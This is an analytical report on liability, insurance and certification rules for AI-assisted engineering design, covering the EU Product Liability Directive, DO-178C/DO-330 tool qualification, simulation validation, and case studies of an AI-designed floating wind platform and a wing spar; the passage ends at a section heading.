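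As before, the manufacturer is liable even if it was not at fault. A company that has someone else design its product counts as the manufacturer, so the engine maker could not avoid liability by blaming a consultancy or an AI tool. If the engine maker is based outside the EU, the mechanic can also claim from the importer.

The Directive covers death, personal injury including recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the loss of private data. It covers the mechanic's injury, but not the airline's damaged engine or the income the airline loses while the aircraft is grounded. The airline would have to claim for those losses under its contract or other national law. The Directive also excludes nuclear accidents where international conventions already assign liability for them.

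Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. Airliners often fly for longer than ten years. If a bracket sold in 2027 first broke in 2039, the mechanic would have to rely on other law, such as negligence.

Software is now explicitly a product, whether it is installed on a device or supplied over the internet. This matters most for software inside products, but the rules on evidence could affect any AI-designed part. Once a claimant presents enough facts to make a claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets. For an AI-designed bracket, the evidence might include the instructions to the tool, rejected versions, warnings and the engineer's review notes. The court can also require the manufacturer to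 present the evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling new documents.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But in several situations the court presumes part of the case, and the manufacturer has to disprove it.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
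| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary or foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

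The preamble gives machine learning as an example of the complexity that can justify the presumption in the last row, and a claimant can benefit from it without explaining how an AI system works. The presumption may make little difference to the claim against the engine maker, because the mechanic has to prove that the bracket was unsafe, and a metallurgist can do that by examining the broken surface, without knowing about the AI tool. It would help much more in a claim against the AI vendor, where the mechanic has to link the injury to a fault in the software.

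Manufacturers keep several defences. They can show that the defect probably arose after the product left their control, or that a legal requirement caused it. The second defence offers only narrow protection for certified products. It would apply if a rule forced the engine maker to use the wrong alloy, but not merely because the regulator had accepted the maker's own choice.

Another defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the manufacturer knew. This defence could become harder to use as AI checking tools improve. If an available tool would have flagged the wrong fatigue value, the engine maker could hardly argue that the defect was undiscoverable. Countries can also remove the defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith, while Germany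 keeps it for most products.

A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person under the Directive. Businesses can still try to recover the money from each other under national law, but the fee cap in an AI vendor's licence may limit how much the engine maker can recover from the vendor.

### Whether the Directive covers a design tool

An AI design tool is software, so it is a product under the Directive, and its provider counts as a manufacturer. A company that sells the tool under its own brand is also a manufacturer, even if another firm built the AI model. Being a manufacturer does not by itself determine whether either company owes compensation to a mechanic hurt by a bracket designed with the tool.

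The mechanic could not treat the vendor as the maker of a defective component. The lawyer Kiefer explains in *Software providers beware* that software makers are liable as component makers for software integrated into a product, but a design tool stays on the engineer's computer and does not become part of the engine.

The mechanic would have to argue that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The Directive may allow this argument, because it protects anyone harmed by a defective product, not just its users. The engineer's failure to notice the error would not reduce what the vendor owed the mechanic, since a third party's fault does not lower a manufacturer's liability. But the preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, and a wrong number in a stress report looks a lot like information. The vendor could also argue that nobody is entitled to expect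 a design tool to be safe without an engineer's review.

The vendor may face greater liability if the output is a file that directly controls a machine. Such a digital manufacturing file is a product in its own right, and the preamble gives the example of a faulty design file for a 3D-printed object that harms someone. A consultancy that used AI to design the bracket and sold a print-ready file could be strictly liable for the file, whereas one that sold only a stress report probably would not be. If the AI tool generates the file from the engine maker's instructions, it is unclear whether the vendor or the engine maker developed it.

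No court has yet ruled on these points under the new rules. Based on the text alone, a claim against the vendor is arguable but much weaker than one against the engine maker. Until courts decide otherwise, forecasters should assume that manufacturers will bear most of the cost of design errors that AI tools introduce.

### National laws and the dispute over AI liability

Many countries are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that three had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws, seven had taken only initial steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany then passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria's justice ministry finished consulting on a draft on 12 November, but on 4 December Januschewsky could find no government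 bill before parliament.

Delay matters because an injured person generally cannot enforce an untransposed directive against a private company. The bracket claim could therefore have different outcomes in Vienna and Munich for a while. Some differences may last longer. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties" than the Directive. This could make the presumptions easier to obtain in those countries, if the EU courts allow it.

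The EU is also arguing about separate liability rules for AI. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In an October 2026 parliamentary debate, Socialist and Green members called for new legislation, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also called the AI Act sufficient. The split does not entirely follow party lines. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, names the centre-right member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

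The parliamentary debate focused on a global framework for AI, and much of it concerned the withdrawn directive. According to Jahangir, recent incidents involving AI agents have intensified the argument over liability. A broad new law might make design-tool vendors easier to sue, but the Commission opposes one, so a forecast for the next few years should not assume it will pass.

### How insurers treat AI

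An engineer's professional liability policy typically covers negligent work regardless of which software the engineer used. A manufacturer's product liability policy similarly covers injuries from its products. But some insurers have begun to add exclusions for AI.

Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for US insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI, including one for general liability policies and one for policies that cover products and completed work. They remove cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. An insurer might argue that this applies to an injury caused by an engine bracket that a generative tool designed, even though the bracket contains no software. The engine maker would answer that the injury arose out of a weak piece of metal. The outcome is hard to predict because courts often read "arising out of" broadly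 but also tend to interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer.

W. R. Berkley, a US commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion in 2025 for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. On an engineer's policy, such wording could remove cover for a design even if AI played only a small part. Insurers choose which policies carry these exclusions, so most engineers and manufacturers may still be covered.

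Evidence from Europe is thinner. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), an article for German insurance brokers, warns that the new law may leave gaps in business policies. Brokers have an interest in selling policy reviews, and the warning concerns the whole law, not AI design in particular. The Commission must report by December 2030 on how the Directive is working, including the availability of product liability insurance.

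### Whether liability slows or speeds adoption

Liability slows adoption most when one party gets the savings and another bears the loss. Suppose an AI tool saves $50,000 on each design, and a serious failure costs $20 million. A company that receives the savings and pays for the failures comes out ahead as long as the tool adds less than a 1-in-400 chance of failure. If extra checking costs $30,000 per design, the limit falls to 1 in 1,000. A consultant who charges a fixed fee keeps the savings and might accept that risk. One who bills by the hour may pass most of the savings to the client and still be sued if the design fails, so they may sensibly refuse even a quite reliable tool.

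The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) offers some evidence that engineers see the risk as theirs. The institute, which belongs to a trade association of US engineering firms, interviewed 21 people from six groups, including firm leaders, clients, insurance and legal professionals, and licensing authorities. They consistently held that the firm and its licensed engineers remain responsible for AI-assisted work. The legal and insurance professionals said that liability comes from failing to review the output properly, not from using AI. A couple of participants reported that some infrastructure owners now put AI clauses in their contracts, on matters such as acceptable use, disclosure and approval.

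The institute chose the participants deliberately and warns that their agreement is not a statistical measure of the profession's views. The study concerns engineering firms that work for clients, not manufacturers' design departments. It shows how informed people think about liability, but not how many firms have rejected an AI tool because of it. Many participants thought that adapting too slowly could be the greater long-term risk.

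Liability could instead speed adoption if courts came to expect AI checking. The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 US appeals court decision. Two tugs without working radios were towing coal barges when a storm sank a barge from each tow. Other tugs in the area had heard the forecast and taken shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting useful devices.

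An injured mechanic's lawyer could make the same argument about a cheap AI checker that finds the wrong fatigue value in seconds. The demonstration would be compelling in court, but perhaps misleading. If the checker also raises 200 false alarms on every design, a careful engineer might reasonably not use it. The precedent also fits manufacturers better than licensed professionals, because courts usually judge professionals by what competent colleagues do. AI checking might therefore have to become common among engineers before skipping it counted as negligence.

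The ACEC Research Institute expects that engineers may in future have to explain why they did or did not use particular AI review processes, but its study cites no case in which an engineer lost for failing to use AI. The argument also supports using AI to check designs more than using it to create them. A firm could meet such an expectation by running an AI review on drawings that people made, although a reliable checker would also make it easier for engineers to sign AI-drafted designs.

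The evidence so far better supports the slowing effect. Manufacturers and engineers already bear the liability, vendors already limit theirs, and some insurers have drafted exclusions. None of this shows how much adoption has slowed, and Idaho's licensing board has reported a rise in AI-generated plans, which suggests that adoption has not stopped. For now, it is more reasonable to treat liability as a reason for extra checking and higher insurance costs than as something that keeps AI out of design work.

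## Whether the rules restrict the AI tool or only its unchecked output

Liability gives manufacturers a reason to check what an AI tool produces. Under the approval rules for flight software, a manufacturer that checks all of the tool's output doesn't need to give the authority evidence about the tool itself. It can skip some of the checks only after tool qualification, which means providing formal evidence that the tool can be trusted without checking every output.

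An AI system may draft any part of the software if a full check follows. The rules for electronics and cars are similar. The rules for mechanical parts differ, because authorities look at the evidence about the part and seldom at the software used to help design it.

### The rule for flight software

Suppliers usually develop flight software under DO-178C, a standard written jointly by the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. A companion standard, DO-330, explains how to qualify tools. The FAA accepts both in its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), and Europe's regulator, EASA, does so in *AMC 20-115D* (2017). A supplier can propose another method, but it has to convince the authority that the result is equally safe, so most follow the standards.

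DO-178C sorts software into levels by what could happen if it failed. A failure at Level A could destroy the aircraft, while one at Level D would have only minor effects. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, 30 of which require a check independent of the developer. Engineers review the requirements, the design and the code, test the software against every requirement, and measure whether the tests exercised every decision in the code.

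A tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates one of these activities and nobody verifies its output as DO-178C prescribes. A supplier that does all the prescribed verification can use the tool without qualifying it. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing from a company that sells testing tools, quotes DO-178C's reason for qualification, which is that the tool should provide "confidence at least equivalent" to that of the work it replaces.

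The FAA's circular refers suppliers to section 12.2 of DO-178C for this test and does not mention AI. EASA has now applied the same principle to AI explicitly. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". If an organisation relies on unverified output in safety-related work, EASA wants it to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper is a policy statement with no legal force, and "may not" allows exceptions, but nothing in the paper suggests that EASA intends to ban AI from drafting.

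### Three uses of AI in flight software

How much qualification a tool needs depends on what it could get wrong and how critical the software is. For tools whose output nobody fully verifies, DO-330 has five qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5.

| Criterion | What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insert an error, because its output becomes part of the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
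| 2 | Miss an error, when the supplier also uses its result to skip other required work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | Miss an error, with no other work skipped | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose a supplier has a large language model write Level A code for a flight-control computer, and the supplier's engineers then review and test the code exactly as they would a colleague's. The model needs no qualification, even though it could easily insert an error, because the engineers do all the checks meant to catch one. The supplier saves time on writing the code but not on verifying it. Verification may take longer if the model adds functions that no requirement calls for, since engineers have to explain or remove them.

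If the supplier skips the code review and some of the tests because the model has been reliable so far, the model falls under criterion 1 and needs TQL-1, the most demanding qualification level. According to Rapita Systems, another vendor of testing tools, the rigour required at that end of the scale approaches that of testing the most critical flight software.

The AI could instead review code that people wrote. If its review replaces one that DO-178C requires, criterion 3 applies and the tool needs TQL-5. If the supplier also drops other required work because the AI found nothing wrong, criterion 2 applies and the tool needs TQL-4 for Level A code. Suppliers can already add AI review to all the normal checks without qualifying the tool. This may catch errors early and avoid rework, but engineers still have to carry out every required review.

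Qualifying a tool at TQL-5 may be faster. The supplier has to define what the tool does in use and test that it does it, but does not have to show how the developers built it. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for these standards, says that the tools used to build a tool also need qualification at TQL-1 to TQL-4, but not at TQL-5, if nobody verifies their output.

A supplier could ask an AI system to write a conventional checking program, such as one that finds every place where code might divide by zero, and qualify that program at TQL-5. The program would give the same answer every time and would not change when the AI company released a new model. This may be one of the quicker ways for AI to reduce checking hours in avionics. It works only for properties that engineers can define precisely, so someone would still have to judge whether the requirements make sense.

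### Electronics and cars

DO-254 is the equivalent standard for airborne electronic hardware, such as programmable chips. *DO-330 Introduction*, by the avionics consultancy AFuzion, states that under both standards, a tool that replaces or reduces a required process needs qualification unless someone verifies its output. An early step in DO-254's own assessment procedure is to determine whether anyone independently assesses the tool's output. If so, the supplier needs no further evidence about the tool. The independent assessment can be a manual review or a comparison with the output of a separate tool.

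AI-written chip designs can therefore follow much the same route as AI-written code. But "hardware" in DO-254 means electronics. The standard does not cover a bracket, a pump or a wing, so it is not good evidence about mechanical engineering.

Carmakers generally follow ISO 26262, a voluntary standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Under the standard, the user of a tool judges whether a malfunction in it could introduce a safety-related error or fail to detect one. If it could, the user judges how likely someone is to prevent or catch the error.

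| Could the tool cause or miss a safety-related error? | Confidence that someone would prevent or catch it | Tool confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not relevant | TCL1 | Not needed |
| Yes | High | TCL1 | Not needed |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 | Needed |
| Yes | Low | TCL3 | Needed, with more demanding methods for critical functions |

An AI tool that writes braking code would normally be rated TCL1 if engineers fully verified the code, but it would be TCL3 if they skipped the verification. A tool-qualification document from the Eclipse Foundation similarly describes TCL3 as users trusting a tool without verifying all its results. An AI tool that checks people's code could be at any of the three levels, depending on whether later tests would catch what it missed.

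The automotive method relies more on judgment, because a carmaker has to estimate how good its later checks are, while an avionics supplier can look up which required activities it has skipped. An optimistic carmaker could therefore classify an AI tool as TCL1 when a more cautious one would not, and adopt it faster under the same standard.

### Why a large language model is hard to qualify

Qualification starts with a description of what the tool should do. A conventional code generator takes diagrams made from a fixed set of blocks, so its developers can specify the code for each block and test it. Suppliers have used qualified generators of this kind for years. A language model accepts any request in ordinary English, and nobody can specify the correct output for every request.

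*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) similarly found that current aerospace standards do not directly fit machine learning inside aircraft, partly because the training data specify how the system behaves. A supplier could reduce the problem by giving the model a narrower job, because a tool that only translates approved, detailed designs into a restricted form of the C programming language is much easier to specify than one that answers any engineering question.

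Frequent updates are another obstacle. Under the FAA's circular, a supplier should analyse the effects of any change to a previously qualified tool or its operating environment. EASA lists new tool versions among the changes to analyse. AI companies often release several models a year and withdraw old ones, whereas the 737 MAX 7 took more than eight years from first flight to approval. A supplier could run a downloadable model on its own computers and never update it, but it would miss years of improvements.

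Language models can also give different answers to the same question. In *AI as Consumer and Participant*, Ji (2026) gave a leading language model a small example vehicle design. It required a car to stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres and did not explain where the figure came from. The model correctly answered that this would take a deceleration of about 3.9 g, more than tyres can provide on any surface. Its reasoning came from its training, since the design file contained none. Ji argues that another version or another prompt would produce a different answer, and that the project's records would give engineers no basis for choosing between them. The paper describes a few probes and does not measure how often answers differ.

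A supplier can reduce the variation by fixing the model, the prompt and the settings. This would help, because DO-330 expects evidence that a tool is deterministic, but it would not be enough. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) points out that repeatability is not validation, since a tool can make the same mistake every time.

### How many trials it takes to trust a tool

A supplier that cannot specify a language model might try to measure how often it fails. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. That rate is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

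After 3,000 trials without a failure, the supplier can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Someone has to establish the correct answer in every trial. The table gives the total checking time for a small task that takes an hour to check, such as a short piece of code, and for a design that takes 40 hours.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Hours at 1 hour per check | Hours at 40 hours per check |
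|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 300 | 12,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 120,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 1.2 million |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 120,000 hours is 60 years of one engineer's time. If the supplier used its real projects as trials, checking the first 3,000 designs and then no more, it would save nothing until design 3,001. Few companies produce that many similar designs before they want a newer model.

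The tool's true failure rate also has to be much lower than the rate the supplier wants to prove. If the true rate is 1 in 3,000, the tool has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. For a 90% chance of no failures, the rate would have to be roughly 1 in 28,000. The supplier can plan in advance to allow one failure, but that raises the number of trials needed from about 3,000 to about 4,700.

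Tan notes that such guarantees depend on how the trials were sampled and apply only to the configuration tested. Success on three thousand brackets would be little evidence that the tool can design pump housings. The trials are also not independent if many are slight variations on one design, because the tool may get them all right for the same reason.

Small, repetitive tasks are more promising because checks take little effort and there are many cases. Even so, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high, since a program with 10,000 AI-written functions would contain about ten faulty ones. DO-330 also relies on a tool's requirements, development and testing, not on a measured failure rate. A supplier that wanted to use statistics would have to persuade the certification authority to accept an alternative method.

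*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA's concept paper on AI treats statistical testing alone as insufficient for AI that runs on aircraft, because no finite set of tests can cover a very large range of inputs.

One possible alternative to qualifying a tool is to use two different tools and compare their answers. DO-330 mentions dissimilar tools as an example of such an alternative, but the details are unsettled. Frédéric Pothon, a specialist in avionics software, says FAS considered a paper on the subject, had difficulty reaching consensus and withdrew the proposal.

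With language models, the two tools may also make the same mistakes. Tan cites research by Kim and colleagues, who found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models, including models from different companies. Suppose each tool is wrong once in 100 cases. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong about once in 10,000. If half of one tool's errors also occurred in the other, both would be wrong once in 200. Comparing their outputs would still catch half of each tool's errors, but it would be a poor replacement for an independent check.

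For most suppliers, checking each output will be cheaper than proving that the tool's outputs don't need checking. The rules therefore restrict the automation of checking more than the automation of drafting. A better AI model can make drafting almost free under the current rules, but it reduces the required checking only if it produces designs that are easier to verify, or if the supplier can qualify a tool to do some of the verification.

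### When simulation can replace a physical test

Engineers have used computer-aided design and stress-analysis software on mechanical parts for decades without qualifying it under DO-330. For an AI-designed bracket, much depends on whether the maker can show its strength by calculation or has to test real brackets until they break.

The US rule for airliner structures, section 25.307, allows a manufacturer to rely on structural analysis only for the kind of structure on which "experience has shown this method to be reliable". In other cases, the manufacturer has to run tests. EASA's guidance on the equivalent European rule distinguishes three situations:

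- A new structure differs significantly from earlier tested designs in its shape, material or the way it carries loads. The manufacturer normally has to support its analysis with new strength tests.
- A similar new structure uses concepts comparable to those of a tested design. Earlier test results can support the analysis, along with some limited new testing.
- A derivative structure is nearly identical to those on which the manufacturer has already validated its method. Analysis supported by earlier tests can be enough.

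Certification rules favour AI tools that make modest changes to proven designs. If a tool turns a tested bracket into a slightly lighter one with the same alloy and load paths, the maker may need no new strength test. But the maker will probably have to test a branching, bone-like shape that nobody has built, even if it is better. A company that wants fast approval might therefore restrict the tool to designs close to earlier ones, losing some of the possible weight savings.

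Aircraft seats show how the simulation route works. An airliner seat has to withstand dynamic crash tests with peak decelerations of at least 14 g mainly downward and 16 g forward. The regulations also accept "rational analysis" based on dynamic tests of a similar seat. Under FAA guidance, a manufacturer can validate a computer model against such tests and then use it for other versions of the seat. If an AI tool generated 50 variations on a tested seat, the manufacturer could use the model for them as long as they stayed within what it can cover. Seats that failed in new ways would need new sled tests.

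The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard V&V 10 sets out the steps for validating a structural simulation model. Engineers first check that the software solves its equations correctly. They then check the particular calculation, for example by dividing the part into smaller and smaller elements until the predicted stress stops changing. Finally, they compare predictions with physical experiments and allow for the uncertainty in both. Tan found with an AI-designed wing spar that a stress value that looks safe is not enough without this evidence.

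Another ASME standard, V&V 40, covers how much evidence is needed to trust a simulation used for a medical device. The amount depends on how much the decision relies on the simulation and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A simulation that helps choose which of five implants to test needs relatively little evidence, because the test will reveal a mistake. A simulation that replaces the test needs far more. The US Food and Drug Administration recognises the standard and published similar guidance in 2023.

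AI can also replace the simulation. A neural network trained on thousands of stress calculations can estimate the stress in a new shape almost instantly, which is useful for searching through many designs. To submit the network's estimate as evidence, the maker would have to validate the network for that kind of part. It will usually be easier to use the network to find a shape and then run one conventional calculation on it. The evidence for the shape then comes from an established check, as it does for AI-written code that engineers verify, and the maker doesn't need to show how the AI found it.

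Some tests will remain slow however quickly AI designs the part. A fatigue test of 10 million load cycles at 30 cycles a second takes almost four days for each specimen. Airframe makers also have to establish material strength statistically. For a critical part with no backup, they need a strength value that 99% of the material will exceed, with 95% confidence. Without assumptions about how strength varies, this takes 299 samples, which is the 3/*n* rule again. But a manufacturer that has measured an alloy can use the data for decades if it keeps the production process under control, whereas results from the same number of trials on an AI tool may be out of date after the tool's next update.

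### What the new AI standards cover

The main new aviation standard for AI applies to systems that fly or manage air traffic, and sets no requirements for the tools engineers use to design aircraft. EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International are writing it jointly, as ED-324 and ARP6983. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers machine-learning models in aeronautical systems and equipment, provided they learned from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The draft excludes the two highest levels of safety criticality, so it could not cover a neural network whose failure might cause a crash.

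The standard is late, but the delays should have little effect on AI-designed parts, which don't need it. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. By that month the target had moved to the end of the year, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical products. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, gives June 2027 as the target for a document with supporting information.

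EASA's AI rules also concentrate on AI in operation. In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of the third issue of its concept paper and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) announced that the draft adds more AI techniques, including reinforcement learning, and advanced automation that can work without a person present, but the announcement did not mention design tools.

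EASA does have a separate strand of work on "Trustworthy AI tools", planned for 2024 to 2027 alongside the new rules and the concept paper. It appears in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia. The September 2026 conference paper is the best indication of where this work is heading. It would make qualification depend on the risk and on whether anyone verifies the output.

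The most direct attempt to write rules for AI tools may be a draft international standard from outside aviation, ISO 22440, which covers AI and functional safety. ELISA reports that it has an appendix on how to classify and qualify AI tools. If regulators accept the appendix's methods, suppliers might gain a practical way to skip some checks. Until then, a supplier that uses a language model on safety-critical flight software should plan to verify everything the model writes.

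## What happened when AI-generated designs were put through formal checks

Several research teams have recently put AI-generated hardware designs through the kind of checks that precede approval. In the most advanced case, a Chinese classification society gave approval in principle to a foundation for a floating wind turbine. This is a certifier's statement, made before detailed design, that a concept meets the rules. It does not permit anyone to build or operate the product. The other designs went no further than simulation or a test firing.

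### A foundation for a floating wind turbine

A floating wind turbine stands on a steel platform that mooring lines hold in place. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, describe a system that designed such a platform for a 20-megawatt turbine. A large language model directs the work, while conventional engineering programs do the calculations:

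1. The language model turns written requirements into a specification. These include the owner's wishes, the sea conditions at the site and the classification rules.
2. Starting from a published reference platform, an optimisation program removes steel where it carries little load and adds it where the load is high.
3. The system enlarges the layout for the bigger turbine. It keeps the height and first scales the width with the square root of the power, so a turbine four times as powerful starts with a platform twice as wide.
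4. A second optimiser adjusts diameters and wall thicknesses to save weight. The platform may tilt by no more than 5 degrees on average, and its stresses, vibration and fatigue damage must stay within set limits.
5. A simulation of the wind, waves, structure and turbine controls tests the design in normal and extreme conditions.
6. The system produces drawings and a report, and a scoring program decides whether the design is good enough to stop.

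When a calculation fails, the system chooses from a predefined set of corrections, such as a finer mesh or a shorter time step. The language model coordinates the programs, while established optimisers do most of the searching.

The resulting design needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, 8.1% less than the 278 tonnes for TuQiang, a Chinese 20-megawatt demonstration platform that took more than 200 researchers and engineers two years to develop. This would save about 450 tonnes for the whole platform. The estimated capital cost also falls by 8.1%, from ¥19,800 to ¥18,197 per kilowatt.

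This comparison favours the AI design in two ways. The TuQiang team developed a demonstration unit, while the AI system produced a concept, and detailed design may add steel. The two projects also share people. TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation are both co-authors of the AI study, and the chief engineer supplied TuQiang's design information. The AI system could therefore build on much of what the 200 people had learned. Its result is good evidence that software can improve on a design its developers know well, but not that three months of work can replace a two-year programme. (Setting up the system took about three person-months.)

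### What people did during the review

The team submitted the same kind of documents as any other applicant, including drawings, stability reports, strength calculations and a mooring analysis. The China Classification Society's experts then asked three rounds of questions. The first covered the design's overall rationale and stability, the second its strength and fatigue life, and the third its moorings and behaviour in extreme conditions.

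Yu and colleagues write that they "responded with supplementary analyses and design revisions", so the concept the society accepted differed somewhat from the software's final version. They say the system's logs helped them answer faster, because they could trace each question to the calculation behind it. But they do not report how long the review took, how many hours people spent on it, or whether people or the software revised the design. A forecaster would need those details to estimate how much time AI saved on approval.

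The society's side of such a review might also get faster. An official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says AI is already shortening the agency's licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

The foundation still has to go through detailed design, inspection during fabrication and final approval. The system does not produce welding maps, inspection schedules or plans for lifting the structure in the yard. It also cannot arrange the wave-tank tests that may be needed to determine how the platform behaves in breaking waves. Yu and colleagues leave detailed design and construction entirely to people, and think the engineer who submits a design should remain accountable for it.

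The case shows that a classification society will accept an AI-generated concept when conventional calculations support it and people answer the society's questions. It offers little information about the later stages, which produce much of the compliance evidence.

### Whether the system's score predicts approval

The scoring program is meant to predict whether a certifier would accept a design, so the team does not have to submit every candidate. It takes two to five minutes per design. Steel use counts for 30% of the score and cost for 25%, while capacity, ease of construction and fatigue life count for 15% each. The system stops when a design scores at least 85 out of 100 overall and at least 60 in every category.

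The submitted design scored 91. Yu and colleagues conclude from its acceptance that the threshold of 85 is "a faithful predictor of professional regulatory judgment", but one accepted design cannot establish this. They submitted nothing that scored below 85, so the society might have accepted a design that scored 70 too. One success doesn't show that designs above 85 usually pass either, because a single submission would have a 20% chance of passing even if only one in five such designs did. The society also let the team revise the design until every question was closed, which made it easier to pass than a test with one attempt.

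The threshold is also a poor test of whether a design can be approved. It is the 90th percentile score among reference projects that had already passed a regulatory review, so it would reject roughly nine in ten of those projects.

The score is better understood as a measure of how competitive a design is. Steel and cost make up 55% of it, and a classification society does not reject a platform because of its cost. A design that scored 90 in four categories and the minimum of 60 for fatigue life would get 85.5 overall, enough for the top grade. The system checks strength, tilt and fatigue limits separately, and those checks probably did more than the score to make the design acceptable.

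The team also compared its scores for 11 real floating wind projects, ranging from 2 to 20 megawatts, with a second set that rated the projects against published classification rules. The rank correlation was 0.717, where 1 means both sets put the projects in the same order and 0 means no relationship. But the researchers produced both sets themselves and had already used the same projects to calibrate the scoring program. The sample is also very small. If the correlation was calculated from 11 projects, its 95% confidence range is roughly 0.2 to 0.9, so the true agreement could be weak or very strong.

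The reported rate of high agreement is also hard to reconcile with a sample of 11 projects. The team counts two scores as in high agreement if both are at least 60 and they differ by no more than 15 points, and reports that 89% of projects meet this standard. But nine of 11 projects would be 82%, and ten would be 91%. The team could have reached 89% by leaving out two projects and finding high agreement in eight of the other nine, or by counting each project's five categories separately and finding it in 49 of 55. The team also describes the sample as 11 projects in some places and "more than 11" in others.

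A fairer test would be to submit several designs that scored above the threshold and several that scored below it to a certifier who did not know the scores. Until someone does this, the score is useful for choosing between candidates but should not count as evidence that a design will be approved.

### A wing spar divided into 17 units of work

Tan's study of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing, shows in more detail where people are still needed. Tan divided the structural analysis of a 2.4-metre aluminium segment into 17 units of work. Before starting, Tan decided how AI could take part in each unit and who or what could accept the result.

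| Who does the work and who accepts it | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI produces the result and fixed checks accept or reject it | 1 | Writing the program that creates the spar's geometry |
| AI drafts the result and a person accepts or rejects it | 4 | Setting the acceptance criteria |
| A person decides, with advice from AI | 6 | Judging whether the analysis is adequate |
| Established software does the work without AI | 6 | Calculating the stresses |

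Ten of the 17 units needed a decision by a person. This suggests that much of the remaining human work would be choosing criteria and interpreting results, which a faster drafting tool does not remove. The count does not measure the share of working time, since some units take much longer than others and Tan did not compare the process with a manual one.

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the geometry program. It could not see the engineer's reference program or the code that would check its work. The 23 checks tested whether the output was valid and measured the spar's outlines, holes, stiffeners and areas. Tan had tried the checks on 32 test cases, some with deliberate errors, and the results were all correct. If the AI had failed three times, an engineer would have written the program and put it through the same checks.

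The AI's program passed all 23 checks on the first attempt. One success is not enough to estimate how often the model would pass, but Tan did not need that estimate because the checks would have worked on a program from any source. The same is true of full verification for AI-written flight software.

Tan repeated the stress calculation with smaller elements to see whether the result stopped changing. To pass this test, the peak stress could change by no more than 5% between the medium and fine meshes. In the flange, the strip along the edge of the beam, it rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals, a change of 25.9%. A stiffener also failed, with a change of 16.4%.

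The flange stress was still only 53% of the level at which the alloy starts to deform permanently, so a hurried engineer might have passed it. Tan's rule did not allow this, and all four stress criteria were referred for human judgement. The two buckling criteria passed because their results had settled and were well above the required margin.

No authority reviewed the spar. Tan set the project's criteria and also made the human judgements, and does not claim that the result meets certification requirements.

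### Passing a check and meeting the requirement

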